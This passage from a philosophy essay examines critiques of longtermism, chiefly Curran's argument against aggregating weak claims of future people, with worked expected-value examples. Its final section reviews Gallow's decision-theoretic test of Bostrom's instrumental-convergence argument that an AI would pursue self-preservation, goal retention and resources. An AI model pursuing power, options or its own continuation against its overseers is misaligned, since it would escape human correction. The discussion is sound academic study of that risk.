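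Thorstad can't easily make that complaint, because in his 2023 update he listed fanaticism and expected value maximization among the views he accepts or is sympathetic to. A critic with those sympathies has to argue that a long, safe future is even less likely than longtermists suppose, or that we have even less power to affect it. This may be why so much of his work attacks the Time of Perils Hypothesis, which, if true, would bring r down.

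### Many weak claims against one strong claim

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, challenges aggregation, the step in which we add up benefits across people. She can make this objection while accepting all of the longtermist's numerical estimates. She published a revised version in 2025 as *Longtermism and Aggregation*.

The usual example used against aggregation comes from T. M. Scanlon. A technician is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the station must interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Most of us think the station should free him at once, without asking how many viewers there are. No single viewer's loss compares with his suffering, and no one experiences all the viewers' small losses combined.

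Few philosophers want to rule out adding up people's claims altogether, since most would save five strangers from death rather than one. A common compromise is to add up claims only when each is reasonably close in strength to the strongest competing claim. A thousand people facing paralysis might then outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches could.

The sceptic about aggregation can also agree that the world would contain more well-being if the match went on. Her scepticism is deontic, meaning it concerns what we ought to do.

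Curran argues that work on catastrophic risk typically leaves each future person with only a very weak claim to our help. Suppose a donor can pay for a treatment that is sure to save a sick child, who otherwise has a 90 per cent chance of dying and losing 60 years of life. The same money could instead cut the risk of a future catastrophe by one in a million. That catastrophe would kill ten billion people, each of whom would lose 80 years of life.

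| | The child | The future people |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for each person | 60 years | 80 years |
| Chance that the gift prevents it | 9 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected gain for each person | 54 years | 42 minutes |
| Total expected gain | 54 years | 800,000 years |

Adding up the gains favors cutting the risk, since the total is almost 15,000 times the child's gain. But if we compare people one at a time, as the technician's case suggests, the child stands to gain 54 years, while each person who benefits from cutting the risk stands to gain less than an hour.

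This way of measuring claims is *ex ante*, meaning that it is based on people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Used alone, it can lead to terrible choices. Suppose a vaccine lowers the risk of death by one in a million for each of ten billion people, independently. Each person again gains only 42 minutes in expectation, so the child would come first, even though the vaccine would prevent about 10,000 deaths.

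Many sceptics about aggregation therefore measure claims *ex post*, by how people fare in the actual outcome. Without the vaccine, we can be practically certain that about 10,000 people will die who could have lived, even though we can't name them yet. Each has a claim at least as strong as the child's, so the vaccine takes priority.

The catastrophe is different because the gift has a one in a million chance of saving all ten billion future people, and otherwise saves nobody. After the fact, there will almost certainly be no one who can complain that the donor chose the child. In the unlikely case that the gift would have saved them, billions of people could complain, but we should presumably discount their complaints for the improbability of that case, which again leaves each with about 42 minutes. Curran can therefore say that the claims are weak on both ways of measuring them without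 saying that a future life counts for less.

Her argument doesn't apply to every project for the distant future. Suppose a badly sealed store of nuclear waste will almost certainly poison someone in 3,000 years, and we can prevent that at modest cost. Then someone will almost certainly have a strong claim on us, however distant they are. Her argument counts more against work to prevent catastrophe, because that work usually offers a small chance of an enormous benefit.

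A defender of aggregation can point out that the vaccine gift and the catastrophe gift are identical from any one person's point of view. Each lowers that person's risk of death by one in a million, and each saves 10,000 lives in expectation. It seems odd that your claim to help should depend on whether strangers will live or die along with you. Curran's side can answer that the vaccine case will have actual victims to whom we owe a justification, while the catastrophe case will almost certainly have none. How good that answer is depends on whether morality is basically about justifying ourselves to individuals.

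The defender can also ask whether we should judge each donor's act separately or what the donors do together. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and 100,000 donors could remove the danger if each lowered the probability by one in a million. If every donor compares claims one at a time, each will choose to save a child. Together they will save about 90,000 children and leave ten billion people with a 10 per cent chance of being killed. If the donors had decided as a group, each future person would have stood to gain 8 years in expectation. This is much closer to the child's 54 years, and perhaps close enough to count under the compromise rule.

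This objection seems hard to answer. Governments and large foundations do decide on big programmes as a whole, so Curran's argument is strongest for a single donor, or where even a large programme could lower the risk only slightly. Her best reply may be that even large programmes could lower many risks only slightly, and that a donor who can't coordinate with others must judge her own gift by itself.

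In 2023 Thorstad planned an instalment on Curran's paper, as well as ones on Lloyd's and Pettigrew's, but Curran's was not among the three he had listed by the end of 2024. When a reader asked for good critiques of effective altruism, Thorstad included her paper among several "worth reading". He recommended it even though it starts from totalism, which adds up well-being across people without restriction and is some distance from his own views.

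### Whether the danger is there

The catastrophe in the example had a 10 per cent chance of happening, and longtermists often defend figures of that size by pointing to artificial intelligence. One of their main arguments starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would pursue some of the same means, which is the subject of Gallow's planned guest post. Bostrom says these means include self-preservation, keeping one's desires, self-improvement and acquiring resources, and he infers that a superintelligent machine would by default cause an existential catastrophe.

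In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the inference. He supposes that an agent's basic desires are picked at random and works out which choices it is more likely to make. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave it more options later.

A small example shows where the first bias comes from. An agent has three options. Two lead to one certain outcome each, and the third is a coin toss between two further outcomes. Each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, and an average is less likely than a single value to be very high, so the coin toss is the best option only about 29 per cent of the time, against about 35 per cent for each certain option. The bias is small, and it disappears if the agent has only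 one certain option besides the coin toss.

The bias towards more choices can be larger. If one door leads to three possible outcomes and another leads to one, the best of the four is behind the first door three times out of four.

Gallow finds no similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and he thinks his results support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best. A defender of Bostrom would say that resources and power give an agent more choices later, so much of the danger remains because of the third bias. That may often be true, but it depends on the agent's situation, and an agent could also have many choices without taking anything from anyone.

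Engineers also train a machine towards particular goals rather than picking its desires at random. This could make a desire for power much less likely than in Gallow's model, or much more likely if the training rewards that desire.
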